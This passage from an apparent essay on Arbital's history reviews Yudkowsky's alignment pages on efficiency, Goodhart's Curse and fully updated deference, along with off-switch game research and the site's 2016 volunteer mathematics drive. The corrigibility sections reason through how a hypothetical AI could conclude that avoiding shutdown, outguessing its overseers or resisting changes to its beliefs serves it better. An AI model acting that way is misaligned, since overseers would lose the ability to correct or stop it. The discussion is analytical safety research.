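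So the pages left contributors very little to do between fixing a comma and solving a research problem, the range where much of Wikipedia's work happens. LessWrong's team recognized this difficulty when it took over the pages, and it asked anyone editing the good ones to meet a much higher standard, particularly on pages written in a single author's voice.

### Who read them before 2018

Most of Arbital's visitors came for Bayes' rule, so the site's total traffic is a poor measure of how many people read the alignment pages. Andreev recalled that many months passed after the first version opened before any MIRI researchers other than Yudkowsky slowly began to use it. Readers pressed "like" on some alignment pages, including Christiano's "Modeling AI control with humans" and Yudkowsky's "The rocket alignment problem", in which characters talk about space travel the way people talk about AI.

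The most useful evidence of who read the pages is in the comments on Andreev's postmortem in early 2018. One commenter had searched Google for links from LessWrong to Arbital and found none outside LessWrong's little-read wiki. The commenter remembered only one LessWrong post on the subject, which asked why nobody was linking to Yudkowsky's great explanations. The search missed a post in which another commenter had linked to "Rescuing the utility function". That commenter had found the pages by accident, when somebody on an alignment research forum mentioned that Yudkowsky was writing on Arbital.

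Strangely, the regulars of a forum Yudkowsky founded needed luck to find his main work on alignment. When a commenter posted a link to the alignment pages, warning that it loaded slowly, a reader replied that they were amazing. The reader thought they gave a better concrete understanding of the subject than *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI. That is one person's opinion, but *Superintelligence* was the best-known book in the field, and the reader had evidently read both.

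Another commenter thought the obscurity was deliberate. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky could have had ten or a hundred times as many readers if he had shared his best Arbital essays on Facebook once a month. Because this was so easy, the commenter reasoned, Yudkowsky must have known he could do it and chosen to wait until the product was finished. The commenter who had found the site by accident thought this made sense.

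Yudkowsky's remarks fit this explanation, although they don't confirm it. He wrote in the same discussion that no version of Arbital the team built had reached the point where he expected it to attract lots of users, and that he had said so at the time. Andreev remembered arguing with him about this in 2015. Andreev wanted users early, to find out whether they were building the right thing. Yudkowsky thought he could tell without them, and that he could bring in users as soon as the product was ready. His claim about bringing in users was never tested, because the product never got that far.

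If Yudkowsky was waiting, the small readership doesn't show how good the writing was. The delay would still have hurt the wiki, because a wiki's editors come from its readers. One commenter thought that people get involved in Wikipedia because they feel an urge to correct something wrong on the internet. The alignment pages contained plenty to disagree with, but most of the people who would have disagreed didn't know the pages existed.

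### What happened to the names

LessWrong's team thinks the pages deserved many more readers than they got. It described Yudkowsky's terms instrumental convergence and corrigibility as well known by 2025, epistemic and instrumental efficiency as less well known, and "pivotal act" as misunderstood.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used the name "instrumental convergence" before Andreev wrote any code. It refers to the idea that some subgoals, such as gathering resources and preventing shutdown, are useful for almost any goal. The book also has the Orthogonality Thesis and a discussion of "mind crime". "Corrigibility", a paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, was in circulation before Arbital's first version opened. "Coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do what humans would want if they knew more and thought faster, dates from 2004. Anybody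 could have learned these terms without visiting Arbital, so their success is weak evidence that people read the pages.

Yudkowsky also renamed some concepts. Bostrom had used "genie" for an AI that carries out a series of limited jobs for its user, and Yudkowsky called it a "task-directed AGI". Another Arbital page, "Behaviorist genie", kept the older word. It was about an AI that is not allowed to model minds in much detail.

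"Pivotal act" is a better test of Arbital's influence. The archived index lists the page as "Pivotal event" and LessWrong lists it as "Pivotal Act", so the name changed at some point. A pivotal act must make a large positive difference to how things stand a billion years from now, and LessWrong's example is an upset of the gameboard that amounts to a decisive win. Someone who only heard the phrase in conversation might apply it to any important step, such as a good law or a successful experiment. This is roughly the misunderstanding you would expect if many people picked up the phrase and few read the page, though LessWrong's team did not explain what it had in mind.

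"Context disaster" fared worse. Yudkowsky used it for designs that behave well during development, while the AI is fairly weak, but much less well once it is smarter and out in the world. LessWrong's team noted that the current word is "misgeneralization". Machine learning researchers already used "generalize" for how a system handles cases it has not seen before, so they could work out roughly what misgeneralization was without reading Yudkowsky.

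The field's name also changed. Arbital's index includes a page called "AI alignment", a "Glossary (Value Alignment Theory)" and a list of "Researchers in value alignment theory". In a wiki with active editors, someone with only a little knowledge of the subject could make these names consistent in an afternoon. LessWrong's 2025 list still used the old title "Context disaster", with the modern term in a note beside it.

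## Three alignment pages examined: efficiency, Goodhart's Curse and fully updated deference

Three of Yudkowsky's alignment pages form one argument when read in order. The page on efficiency precisely defines "smarter than you". The page on Goodhart's Curse explains why a very capable machine would turn small mistakes in its goals into large ones. The page on fully updated deference explains why making the machine unsure of its goals might not help. LessWrong's 2025 reading list, *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*, puts efficiency in its top group and the other two in a second group of good but less accessible pages.

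### Efficiency: no mistakes that you can see coming

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. This applies to both the agent's beliefs and its actions.

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't tell which way its estimates are wrong. Suppose a superintelligence estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. It won't get the exact number, but you should not be able to say beforehand that it will guess 10 percent too high. Any reasoning that led you to expect this is open to the machine too, and it could take off the 10 percent itself. If A is the agent's estimate of a quantity X, then, given everything you know, your expected value for the error is zero:

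E(X − A) = 0

The agent may still be badly wrong. You just have no better guess than the one it gave.

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its plan does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences (however awful or silly), as the best plan you can think of. Yudkowsky's usual example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If plan X seems to yield a million paperclips and you can think of a plan Y that seems to yield two million, you can conclude that the machine won't follow X, unless Y has a flaw you missed or X works better than it appears to. It may not follow Y either, because it may have thought of something better.

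People already treat share prices in roughly this way. If someone claims to reliably predict 10 percent moves in large companies' shares a month ahead, you assume they are mistaken. Prices can be wrong, sometimes by a lot, but nobody can reliably say in which direction. The comparison only covers beliefs, since a market sets prices and doesn't choose plans. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody knows how to get the best design for a nuclear plant by spending a hundred million dollars on a market.

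Yudkowsky used chess to illustrate efficiency in plans. An ordinary player should regard a modern chess program as efficient, because if it makes a strange move, the move is probably good. A grandmaster with hours to think might still find a better one. The same program can therefore be efficient relative to one person and not to another, which is why the definition needs an observer. Yudkowsky added that even the best programs were not yet so strong that every apparent mistake must actually be a clever move. Chess programs have improved a great deal since he wrote that, so the claim may be out of date, but updating it would not settle anything about AI.

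Wikipedia could not have published this page, since the terms were new. The page's main strength is that it replaces an impression with a test. Its main weakness is that it gives little argument that a very intelligent machine would be efficient. Yudkowsky acknowledged that an efficient agent must be able to consider every useful hypothesis and strategy that humans can, but he barely argued that a very intelligent machine would have this ability. One reader offered a proof in the comments, but it assumed that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors, which is most of what the proof was supposed to show.

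Another commenter had a more serious objection. People who worry about AI usually have in mind systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and the commenter saw no sudden change in the danger when a system becomes smarter in *every* way. On this view, efficiency is enough to produce many of the interesting effects but necessary for almost none of them. Someone replied that the concept is a compact answer to people who expect a powerful AI to do something obviously stupid, but conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. The body of the page doesn't include this useful warning.

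### Are corporations superintelligent?

The objection came up in an argument about corporations. People sometimes claim that corporations are superintelligences already, so that we have either survived them or should worry about them instead. A large company can certainly do things no individual can. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* goes through the claim one ability at a time:

| Ability | Does a corporation have it? |
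|---|---|
| Work that many people can share | Yes, far beyond any individual. Boeing can design a much better airliner than one engineer could |
| Work that depends on one line of thought | Roughly at the level of its best employee |
| Epistemic efficiency | No, except perhaps where a company runs a large internal prediction market |
| Instrumental efficiency | No. Outsiders can often see a better strategy |
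| Speed of thought | No advantage over its employees |
| Improving its own intelligence | Very little, since it consists of people |

The example in the second row is a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010. It could have found its strongest player, but its other employees would not have made that player much better, and it would still have lost to the world champion. A game of Go can't be divided among employees the way Boeing divides the design of an airplane among its engineers.

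By this test, a large company's share price may be efficient even though the company isn't. When a board fires a bad chief executive, the share price often jumps, because investors had seen the mistake for years. They could bet on the company's value but could not correct the mistake.

Yudkowsky then listed what a paperclip maximizer would have and a corporation lacks. It could think much faster, run perfectly cooperative copies of itself and rewrite its own algorithms. It would also be willing to kill everybody, whereas even a tobacco company is made up of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. Rival companies, governments and the law also restrain corporations, partly by punishing individual managers. He concluded that the comparison can't show that superintelligence is no more dangerous than a corporation.

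Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes machines that are faster than us, machines that think better, and collectives of many minds. The AISafety.info article *Are corporations superintelligent* uses these types and puts corporations closest to the last. That is a reasonable answer for an encyclopedia, but Arbital's page is more useful in an argument because readers can apply the same questions to a government or a scientific field. On the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, a commenter quoted the point that an argument about AI also appears to apply to corporations, and replied with only a link to the Arbital page. Yudkowsky had hoped that arguments would only need to happen once, and this is about as close as the alignment pages came.

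Yudkowsky gave no figures for his claim that extremely few companies have tried internal prediction markets, or for his guess that the results embarrass overconfident managers. The commenter who disputed efficiency also thought the comparison had a better use, since a good way of keeping organizations true to their purpose might work for AI too. Someone could collect the figures or pursue that suggestion without agreeing with Yudkowsky about superintelligence.

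### Goodhart's Curse: why the best-looking option disappoints

In Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, V stands for what we truly value and U for the proxy a machine uses in its place. Yudkowsky made up the term "Goodhart's Curse" by combining two older ideas.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write more lines than they needed. The optimizer's curse is that if you estimate the value of many options and choose the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high, even if nobody cheats. Similarly, if every bidder in an auction makes an honest guess at what an item is worth, the winner probably guessed too high.

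The reason is simple. Write the proxy as the true value plus an error:

U = V + error

An option can have a high U because its V is high or because the error is high. Choosing the option with the highest U selects for both.

Suppose you have ten options, all worth 0, and you measure each with a standard normal error, so about two thirds of your measurements fall between −1 and 1. Each measurement has a 93 percent chance of being below 1.5, so the chance that all ten are is 0.93 to the tenth power, or about one half. The best-looking option will therefore typically appear to be worth about 1.5. With 1,000 options it appears to be worth about 3.2, and with a million about 4.9, though its true value is still 0. The apparent value rises because you are choosing from more measurements, even though each is as accurate as before and right on average.

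In this example you end up disappointed but lose nothing, because all the options are equally good. You can lose money when some estimates are much rougher than others. In Yudkowsky's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and you estimate them with a typical error of $2. Another five would lose you $20 each, but your typical error for these is $100. The highest estimate among the good actions will be about $12. At least one of the bad actions will probably have a higher estimate, so you will choose a bad one about nine times in ten.

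### What changes with a stronger optimizer

Yudkowsky also claimed that the curse gets worse as the machine gets more powerful. A stronger machine searches more options, including some that nobody had in mind when they wrote the proxy, so it can find smaller loopholes. This requires no ill will, because the machine looks for very high values of U, where U is unusually likely to exceed V. He therefore expected designs that work in weak machines to fail in strong ones.

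It doesn't always happen. Yudkowsky included a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, in which the true values also vary from option to option, following a bell curve with the same spread as the errors. On average, half of a high score is then real. The highest-scoring of 1,000 options appears to be worth 4.6 and is worth about 2.3 on average. That is still much better than choosing at random, and a wider search will do better still.

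The measure could also have a rare flaw that makes one option in 100,000 appear to be worth 50 when its true value is no better than average.

| Options searched | True value of the choice, ordinary errors only | True value of the choice, with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

The strongest optimizer finds the flaw almost every time, but a weak one would almost never find it, so tests on the weak one would show the proxy working well. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how heavily the argument depends on the kind of errors the proxy has, particularly whether very large ones exist.

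Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions convincingly, but he offered a hint using his molecular smiley faces again. They maximize smiles (U) but contain no happiness (V). If we maximized real happiness among humans, though, we would also get more smiles than usual.

Other people took up the question elsewhere. In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, Garrabrant separated three mechanisms, beginning with the ordinary disappointment in the tables above. He soon replaced that post with a version that had four. The *Goodhart's Law* page on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists many later posts, including *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* from May 2023, in which Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa studied a proxy equal to the true value plus an independent error. They found that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme true values,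 hard selection on the proxy eventually gains you nothing. With better-behaved errors, the gains continue. This is a good part of the answer Yudkowsky wanted. A commenter on Arbital's page announces having made progress on the problem with Thomas, but the page still describes the conditions as unknown.

### Can the machine correct its own proxy?

"The Optimizer's Curse" also proposes a remedy, which is to distrust high estimates in proportion to their uncertainty. In the case without flaws, you would halve every score and no longer be disappointed. But this works only if you know how large the errors are. If you didn't know about the rare flaw, you would halve 50 and still choose an option that appeared to be worth 25.

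Yudkowsky considered a more ambitious remedy, in which the machine treats U as an estimate that might be wrong. An estimate needs a target, so the programmers must define one, T, that they hope matches V. As the machine learns, U moves closer to T. Any difference between T and V remains, and the machine will now search for outcomes where the two differ.

His example begins with a machine whose programmers have defined human values as some function of the human brain. At first it knows little about brains, so it listens when people tell it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in full detail and calculates that, under the definition, it should feed everybody heroin. People shout at it to stop. The shouting would once have been evidence about T, but the machine has already measured T, so it learns nothing from the shouting and its uncertainty no longer protects people.

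If the programmers instead made the machine cautious enough to avoid every bad outcome, it might never act. Its frustrated owners would probably switch off the caution in cases that appeared safe, and the machine would then search for mistakes in the definition of "appeared safe". Yudkowsky had more hope for machines that optimize less hard, though he expected loopholes there too. A commenter on Gordon Seidoh Worley's *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* also said that milder optimization weakens the bias without removing it.

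An encyclopedia entry would probably have been much shorter. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* defines the law, illustrates it with a story about a Soviet factory that met its quota with tiny shoes, and explains why it matters for AI, all in about a minute's reading. Yudkowsky's page takes much longer to read but also covers the fixes a clever reader would suggest. Its central argument needs no citation because readers can check it by hand. However, the text doesn't name James Smith and Robert Winkler, who described the optimizer's curse in 2006, which makes the idea harder to look up.

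LessWrong's shorter entry, *Goodhart's Law*, has been edited more than *Goodhart's Curse*. Its edit log lists ten versions, most of them small changes, including one that only graded the entry's quality. The September 2026 copy of *Goodhart's Curse* has almost the same wording as the old Arbital page. It contains two errors that would take seconds to fix. One sentence still begins "On the otherwise" instead of "On the other hand", and the credit to Garrabrant now reads "111", presumably because of an import error.

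### Fully updated deference: why doubt may not keep a machine obedient

People who want a machine to accept correction can tell it that they know something about its true goal that it doesn't, so it should let them switch it off. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why this argument might work and why it might stop working.

Yudkowsky supposed that the machine believes one of three goals, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is right, and at first gives each a one in three chance. No single outcome is good for all three. The machine also believes that humans know which goal is right and will pursue it reasonably well. It starts working mainly on U₁, then sees its programmers walking toward the off-switch. It concludes that U₁ was wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ equally likely.

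Say that each goal scores outcomes from 0 to 100. If the machine carries on alone, its best compromise might score 40 on each of the two remaining goals. If it shuts down, the humans will pursue the right goal, whichever that is, and score 70. The machine should prefer to shut down whenever

0.5 × U₂(compromise) + 0.5 × U₃(compromise) < 0.5 × U₂(humans, if U₂ is right) + 0.5 × U₃(humans, if U₃ is right)

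which here is 40 < 70. The humans don't have to be as capable as the machine. They only have to know what they're doing when the machine doesn't. But the compromise must be a poor one. If the two goals were paperclips and staples, the machine could fill half the universe with each and do better than any plausible human.

So far the machine has had only two choices, to act on its present beliefs or to shut down. Yudkowsky added a third, in which it avoids the off-switch, studies the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then pursues that goal itself. If it succeeds, it scores 100, which is more than 70. Even if a wrong guess scored 0, it would prefer to stay on if it put its chance of guessing right above 70 percent. The machine's belief that the humans know the answer was its reason to obey them, and now it is also a reason to study them instead.

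The general argument has six steps:

1. The machine starts out unsure of its goal and treats human behavior as evidence about it.
2. By staying on, it can gather all the evidence there is. Any doubt that still remains averages out, so the machine then acts as if it had one fixed goal, T.
3. Nobody knows how to set up the initial doubt so that T ends up close to V, what we really want.
4. So when the machine has finished learning, it will want something we don't want and will have the usual reasons to resist us.
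5. If we can predict this, a machine that is epistemically efficient relative to us can predict it too.
6. A consistent reasoner doesn't wait for evidence it already expects. The machine therefore resists now, before it has finished learning.

The sixth step may be less obvious than the others. If you are certain that tomorrow's forecast will convince you to take an umbrella, you have no reason to plan today as if you won't need one. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine well below the level in step 5 might see this too.

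He also tried to rescue the proposal. The programmers could make the machine believe that it can't learn which goal is right. But it obeys humans only because it believes their behavior fits the right goal, so it can learn the goal by watching them. They could make human behavior consistent with either goal, but then humans must be doing things that are good for both, and the machine could probably find something better for both. If they gave it a doubt that no observation could settle, it would pursue the average of the goals, weighted by their probabilities, and have no reason to listen to anyone. If the programmers later tried to change its initial doubts, it would resist just as it would resist a change of goal.

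The argument depends almost entirely on step 3, because if T did end up close to V, a machine that resisted shutdown would be doing so for our benefit. Yudkowsky supported this step by saying that, as of 2017, critics had immediately refuted every formal proposal. He didn't list the proposals or the criticisms in the text, so a newcomer has to take his word for it. The heroin example shows how T could go wrong, but not that it must.

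The page is difficult. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) described struggling with it for a long time before boiling it down to a joke. The humans celebrate having built an AI that pursues their preferences, and the AI announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in their favorite color. It is still learning about the color, but nobody will be able to teach it that people don't want the paperclips. The joke takes a few seconds to read, and a version of it would make an excellent opening for the page. Another reader wrote a whole post titled *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*

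### The off-switch game and the replies

Astral Codex Ten presented the page as MIRI's answer to computer scientist Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows what it is. The robot does best by learning the reward from the human. That year they also applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*.

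The robot in that game has a plan whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human decide. A human who always decides correctly will allow the plan when U is positive and press the switch when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, and this is never less than the robot can get by deciding alone:

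E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting is worth 2 on average, and waiting is worth 5, so the robot leaves the switch alone. The result is attractive because no one had to program the robot to obey.

But if the robot learns more and becomes 99 percent sure that the plan is worth 10, acting is worth 9.84 and waiting 9.90. If the human wrongly presses the switch one time in twenty when the plan is good, the value of waiting falls to about 9.4, and the robot does better by acting. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's problem. The robot deferred because it was uncertain, so it stops deferring once it has learned enough.

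The Berkeley side can reply that this is not a problem, because the robot overrides the human only when the human is probably mistaken, and the human is better off on average. A self-driving car shouldn't stop on the highway because a toddler in the back seat told it to. This reply works if the robot's initial beliefs included the truth.

Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, attacked that condition in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which first circulated in 2017. He showed that if the programmers made an error in the robot's model of possible rewards, the robot could lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. In the example above, suppose the plan is really worth −6, but the programmers left that possibility out, and the robot thinks it must be worth either 10 or 4. When the human presses the switch, the robot can only interpret this as a mistake, because pressing it wouldn't make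 sense at either value. Carey argued for machines that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, checked part of the software works, so that safety doesn't depend on getting every belief right.

Both sides accept that a machine with the right initial uncertainty about its goals would learn to do what we want, but they disagree about whether anyone can get that uncertainty nearly right. Those who think it's possible can regard the loss of obedience as harmless. Those who doubt it are looking for a safeguard that still works after the programmers have made a mistake, and uncertainty about goals can't provide that on its own.

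More recent work has mostly added difficulties or tried other routes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), Andrew Garber, Russell and colleagues gave the robot information that the human lacks. They found that even when the human reasons perfectly, the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown. Letting the two communicate a little can even make the robot defer less. So the original result depended on what the human knows as well as on what the robot believes. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate goal that outranks the machine's task, whereas in the Berkeley proposal deference was supposed to follow from the machine's doubt. The philosopher Thornley wants agents that have no preference about when people shut them down, but two theorems, one from Soares and his colleagues, suggest that such agents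 will be rare under conditions that look ordinary. None of this settles whether step 3 is true.

LessWrong's copy of the page contains none of it. Apart from two added commas, its wording appears to match the archived Arbital page, including the misspelling "uniformative". It still gives the position "as of 2017", and its text mentions neither the off-switch game nor Carey.

A commenter on GreaterWrong's copy praised the page's clarity and suggested an improvement that would take a paragraph to add. In Yudkowsky's example, humans manage alone after the shutdown, but they would almost certainly build a corrected machine, perhaps by repairing the old one. If the humans and their new machine could score 95 instead of 70, the old machine would need to be more than 95 percent sure of finding the right goal before it preferred to stay on.

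## The 2016 drive for volunteer mathematics explanations

In the spring of 2016 the Arbital team changed the site's main subject from AI alignment to mathematics, although it still most wanted to explain alignment. Andreev recalled that the team saw no chance of becoming the next Wikipedia with only alignment pages, most of them by Yudkowsky, because the general public would not use the site and few people would accept what they read there. The team thought good mathematics pages might earn Arbital the respect it could not get by writing only about the dangers of AI.

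The plan was reasonable, since far more people can explain fractions than corrigibility. A proof's correctness also doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a reader who distrusted Yudkowsky could still trust a page on prime numbers. But moving to mathematics meant much more competition. Anyone who wanted to learn about limits already had textbooks, Khan Academy and many blogs, whereas hardly anyone else had written up Yudkowsky's alignment concepts.

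By 2018 Andreev thought the original worry no longer applied, because alignment research had become more respectable. He wrote that if he worked on such a site again, he would go back to building one for Yudkowsky and others who wanted to explain alignment. Nobody knows whether the worry was justified in 2016, because the team switched subjects without trying to recruit alignment writers on the same scale.

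### Finding writers

The team first invited people it already admired. *To math explanations and beyond!*, a 2016 post on Arbital's blog, describes a writing party for several people who could explain mathematics very well. The guests wrote some of the site's first mathematics pages. Soares then continued with an explanation of information theory.

The team also wrote to some forums and many individuals, and Yudkowsky promoted the site on Facebook. The team did not recruit on LessWrong, where many admirers of Yudkowsky's explanations were. When Andreev posted there in 2017, one reader asked whether the company had tried working with existing online communities for teaching and learning mathematics. Andreev mentioned the forums but no partnerships.

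Andreev (2016), in *Author's guide to Arbital*, used the Bayes guide to win over new authors. He claimed it was already the best link to give a whole audience, rather than one person, who needed Bayes' rule explained. That is a good reason to send readers to Arbital but a weaker reason to write for it, because someone with one explanation to offer has little need for software that sorts readers among several.

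Writers who joined could talk to each other in a Slack group, which the documentation described as "where the cool kids hang out". Bruylant helped build a small community there.

Almost everyone who heard about the project liked it. Andreev took some time to realize that they all wanted to *read* intuitive explanations of mathematics, but almost none would write any, even those who could.

Some of the enthusiasm was probably politeness. In 2016 the team approached Qiaochu Yuan, who enjoyed answering questions on Math StackExchange. He said he would think about it, but he only ever made a handful of minor edits. Two years later he explained that he had felt mild social pressure to be enthusiastic, and that back then he had been worse at noticing what bothered him about a plan.

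### The writers' side of the software

A newcomer's changes to a mathematics page went to a reviewer, who could approve or reject them. Reviewers were volunteers who knew enough about a subject to tell when they needed a second opinion. According to Arbital's page on the role, they also graded pages and promoted good contributors to "trusted user". Trusted users could edit most pages directly and add pages to a subject area, or domain, without approval. A domain could also have arbiters, who supervised it and settled disputes.

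The grades ran from stub to A-class, much like the scale Wikipedia's editors use for articles. Arbital's index of its documentation defines them roughly as follows:

| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Stub | A very brief overview |
| Start | A basic overview that may lack important information or have problems of style |
| C-class | Substantial content, but the intended readers may not reliably understand it |
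| B-class | Mostly complete, with no major problems, but still waiting for detailed comments from intended readers and reviewers |
| A-class | Well written and essentially complete |

Wikipedia editors can judge much of an article's quality by checking its sources, but judging an Arbital page meant asking some of its intended readers whether they understood it. A page could hardly get beyond B-class without these readers, so the grading system could not work properly until Arbital had an audience.

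The index also lists twenty tags that requested an edit, such as adding exercises, examples, an image or a summary for less technical readers. Some of these jobs took a minute, such as adding a teaser or attaching a page to its parent. The mathematics pages therefore offered plenty of small tasks, which the alignment pages mostly lacked, so the size of the work can't fully explain the shortage of volunteers. But people tend to make small repairs on pages they are already reading, and few people were reading the mathematics pages.

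For larger jobs, the team tried projects, small drives to fill in one area. One person proposed a project on complex numbers, and another outlined all the work needed for an introduction to the universal property, an idea that unifies many constructions in abstract algebra. The site had a list of pages it might need, and readers could request explanations of topics they wanted to learn. Authors also had style guides, one of which began with a prompt to think of the best mathematics textbook they had ever read and why it was good.

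Arbital had a lot of organization for a site of its size. Large wikis need reviewers and arbiters because strangers keep damaging pages and quarrelling over them, but Arbital's trouble in 2016 was that it had too few contributors.

### About a dozen regulars

At the height of the drive, about a dozen people regularly came to the site and wrote a few pages every week. They liked the small community, spent time in the Slack group, and wanted to write explanations for themselves and their friends. Adele Lopez, for example, wrote pages on combining vectors, elementary algebra and geometric algebra that appear in Arbital's index of liked pages. Andreev singled out the abstract algebra pages as decent, but he thought that overall things moved "way too slow".

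Andreev's description doesn't make clear whether the dozen writers wrote three pages a week each or three in total. At three each, the site gained about 150 pages a month, which would be healthy for a young wiki unless most were very short. At three in total, it gained about 13. Either way, Andreev concluded that the site didn't have enough writers and that the team did not know how to find more.

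Arbital also had few readers, only 50 to 200 a day, and most came from Yudkowsky's old Bayes page. It had a dozen regular writers, or one for every 4 to 17 daily readers. This proportion was very high partly because the team had recruited many of the writers directly. The site had very few readers among whom to find new writers.

Other people were explaining mathematics elsewhere. In *Examples first* (2017), a post on a personal blog, Drossbucket grumbled a little and remarked that Yudkowsky and "the politically sensible thing" rarely go together, but welcomed any attempt to explain mathematics better online. Drossbucket liked to learn from concrete worked examples and described an approach named after two posts by the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

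Andreev gave two accounts of why the team gave up on mathematics later that year. In the comments on *What's up with Arbital?* he wrote that the effort hadn't seemed hopeless and the team still had many ideas to try, but progress was poor. He also worried that a site for explanations would be hard to turn into a site for debate, which had always seemed more important. In his postmortem a year later, he wrote that the team clearly could not build a large community around mathematics. The earlier account is closer to the events and gives more reasons. It also suggests that the company regarded the volunteers' explanations as a step toward a site for debate.

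### Answering a person and writing for nobody in particular

Yuan's comment on the postmortem is the most detailed explanation by someone who declined to contribute. He compared Arbital with Math StackExchange, where he found writing "too easy and addictive". When he answers a question there, he soon gets votes or a note of thanks. The question also gives him a topic and shows him what has confused the person asking, so he can address that confusion.

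Writing an Arbital page seemed to him too much like writing for Wikipedia, which had never appealed to him. He would have to choose the topic himself and guess who his readers were, and he would never know whom he had helped or get any credit for it.

He also disliked the idea of many people writing one long sequence of explanations, and he saw two ways it could go:

- He could write a few pieces of a sequence. Then his pages would make sense only if other people's pages did, and he hadn't checked those. He would also have to fit his explanation into somebody else's way of presenting the subject, even if he thought he had a better one.
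- He could write most of the sequence himself. Then, for each new page, he would have to keep in mind everything the reader had learned from the earlier ones, and do this for several kinds of reader at once. He was not willing to do that casually.

Andreev replied that he now saw even more clearly how far collaborative explanations were from something that can "easily work". He had made a similar point in 2017, saying that answering a question is quick and earns instant credit, while writing a wiki page takes a long time and earns little.

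Another commenter objected that Wikipedia has many of the same drawbacks, and that if it did not exist, people reading the exchange would probably conclude that it couldn't. Most Wikipedia readers never look up who wrote an article, and its editors choose their own topics and write for strangers. The lack of credit and of a known reader explains why Yuan wrote for neither site, but it can't by itself explain why Arbital stalled, since Wikipedia gained an enormous number of articles without people like Yuan.

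The complaint about depending on other people's pages better explains the difference between Arbital and Wikipedia. Wikipedia's article on Budapest is still useful if its article on Hungary is bad, but Arbital's pages were meant to build on one another, so a weak page could spoil a good one that relied on it. The commenter who brought up Wikipedia wondered whether this was the crux. It probably accounts for a good part of the difference, but not all of it, because writers were free to make pages that stood more or less alone, and there were still few such pages.

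Yuan also said he might have changed his mind if the team had asked him to explain logarithms for Alice, then for Bob, then for Charlie, which would have felt much more like answering a series of questions. Arbital had most of the features needed for this. Readers could request explanations, and one concept could have several lenses for different people. But the requests were meant to help the team decide what to prioritize. If writers had received them, along with the reader's name and a description of what had confused them, they could have started a lens by answering a particular reader.

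### Writers without readers

Andreev described Arbital as a two-sided marketplace. It needed writers, but writers wanted readers, and readers wanted good pages. Such a marketplace is hard to start because neither side has a reason to come first.

Arbital gave volunteers little reason to write for it, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose the site had 100 readers on an ordinary day and 80 of them came for Bayes' rule. If the other 20 each opened one of 300 other pages, an average page would get about 24 readers a year. Andreev guessed that a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write. A writer could spend those ten hours on Math StackExchange and have at least one interested reader for every answer.

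The same thing happens to other new sites. One commenter on the postmortem had started a website for students' reviews of their colleges, and expected about half of his acquaintances to spend ten or fifteen minutes on a review as a favor. They didn't, although they liked him and a review takes far less work than an explanation of vectors.

Wikipedia must have had this problem too when it had hardly any articles. But a short article could be useful before anyone had written the related ones, and a visitor could improve it in a minute. This suggests that Wikipedia overcame the problem because its first contributions took so little effort. Andreev agreed that an encyclopedia entry is easier to write than a good explanation, and added that Wikipedia had been one of the first sites of its kind. A commenter doubted that encyclopedia entries are easier to write, since deriving something from first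 principles can be easier than finding a proper source for every statement, as Wikipedia now requires.

That is probably true for someone who knows a proof well, though it doesn't apply to small edits such as adding a date.

Andreev later thought Arbital should have recruited people who already had blogs and let them bring their readers along. Several times in 2016 he considered turning the site into a blogging platform for mathematicians, but that seemed too far from the plan for a wiki. Nobody on the team had experience recruiting users or much liked doing it.

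### A founding Wikipedian's complaint

A commenter who had helped build the Czech edition of Wikipedia gave a different diagnosis. The commenter was almost certainly Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher. The commenter was a founding member of the Czech branch of Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, and Kulveit co-founded that branch, according to *Jan Kulveit*, a short biography from the Foresight Institute. Someone replying to the comment also thanked "Jan".

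Kulveit was the seventh person to register on Czech Wikipedia and later served as an administrator and on its arbitration committee. He had watched several attempts to compete with Wikipedia, including Google's Knol, and had expected all of them to fail. In his view, a dedicated community with its own hierarchy wrote most of Wikipedia, and people misunderstand why it works because they imagine a crowd of random visitors clicking the edit button.

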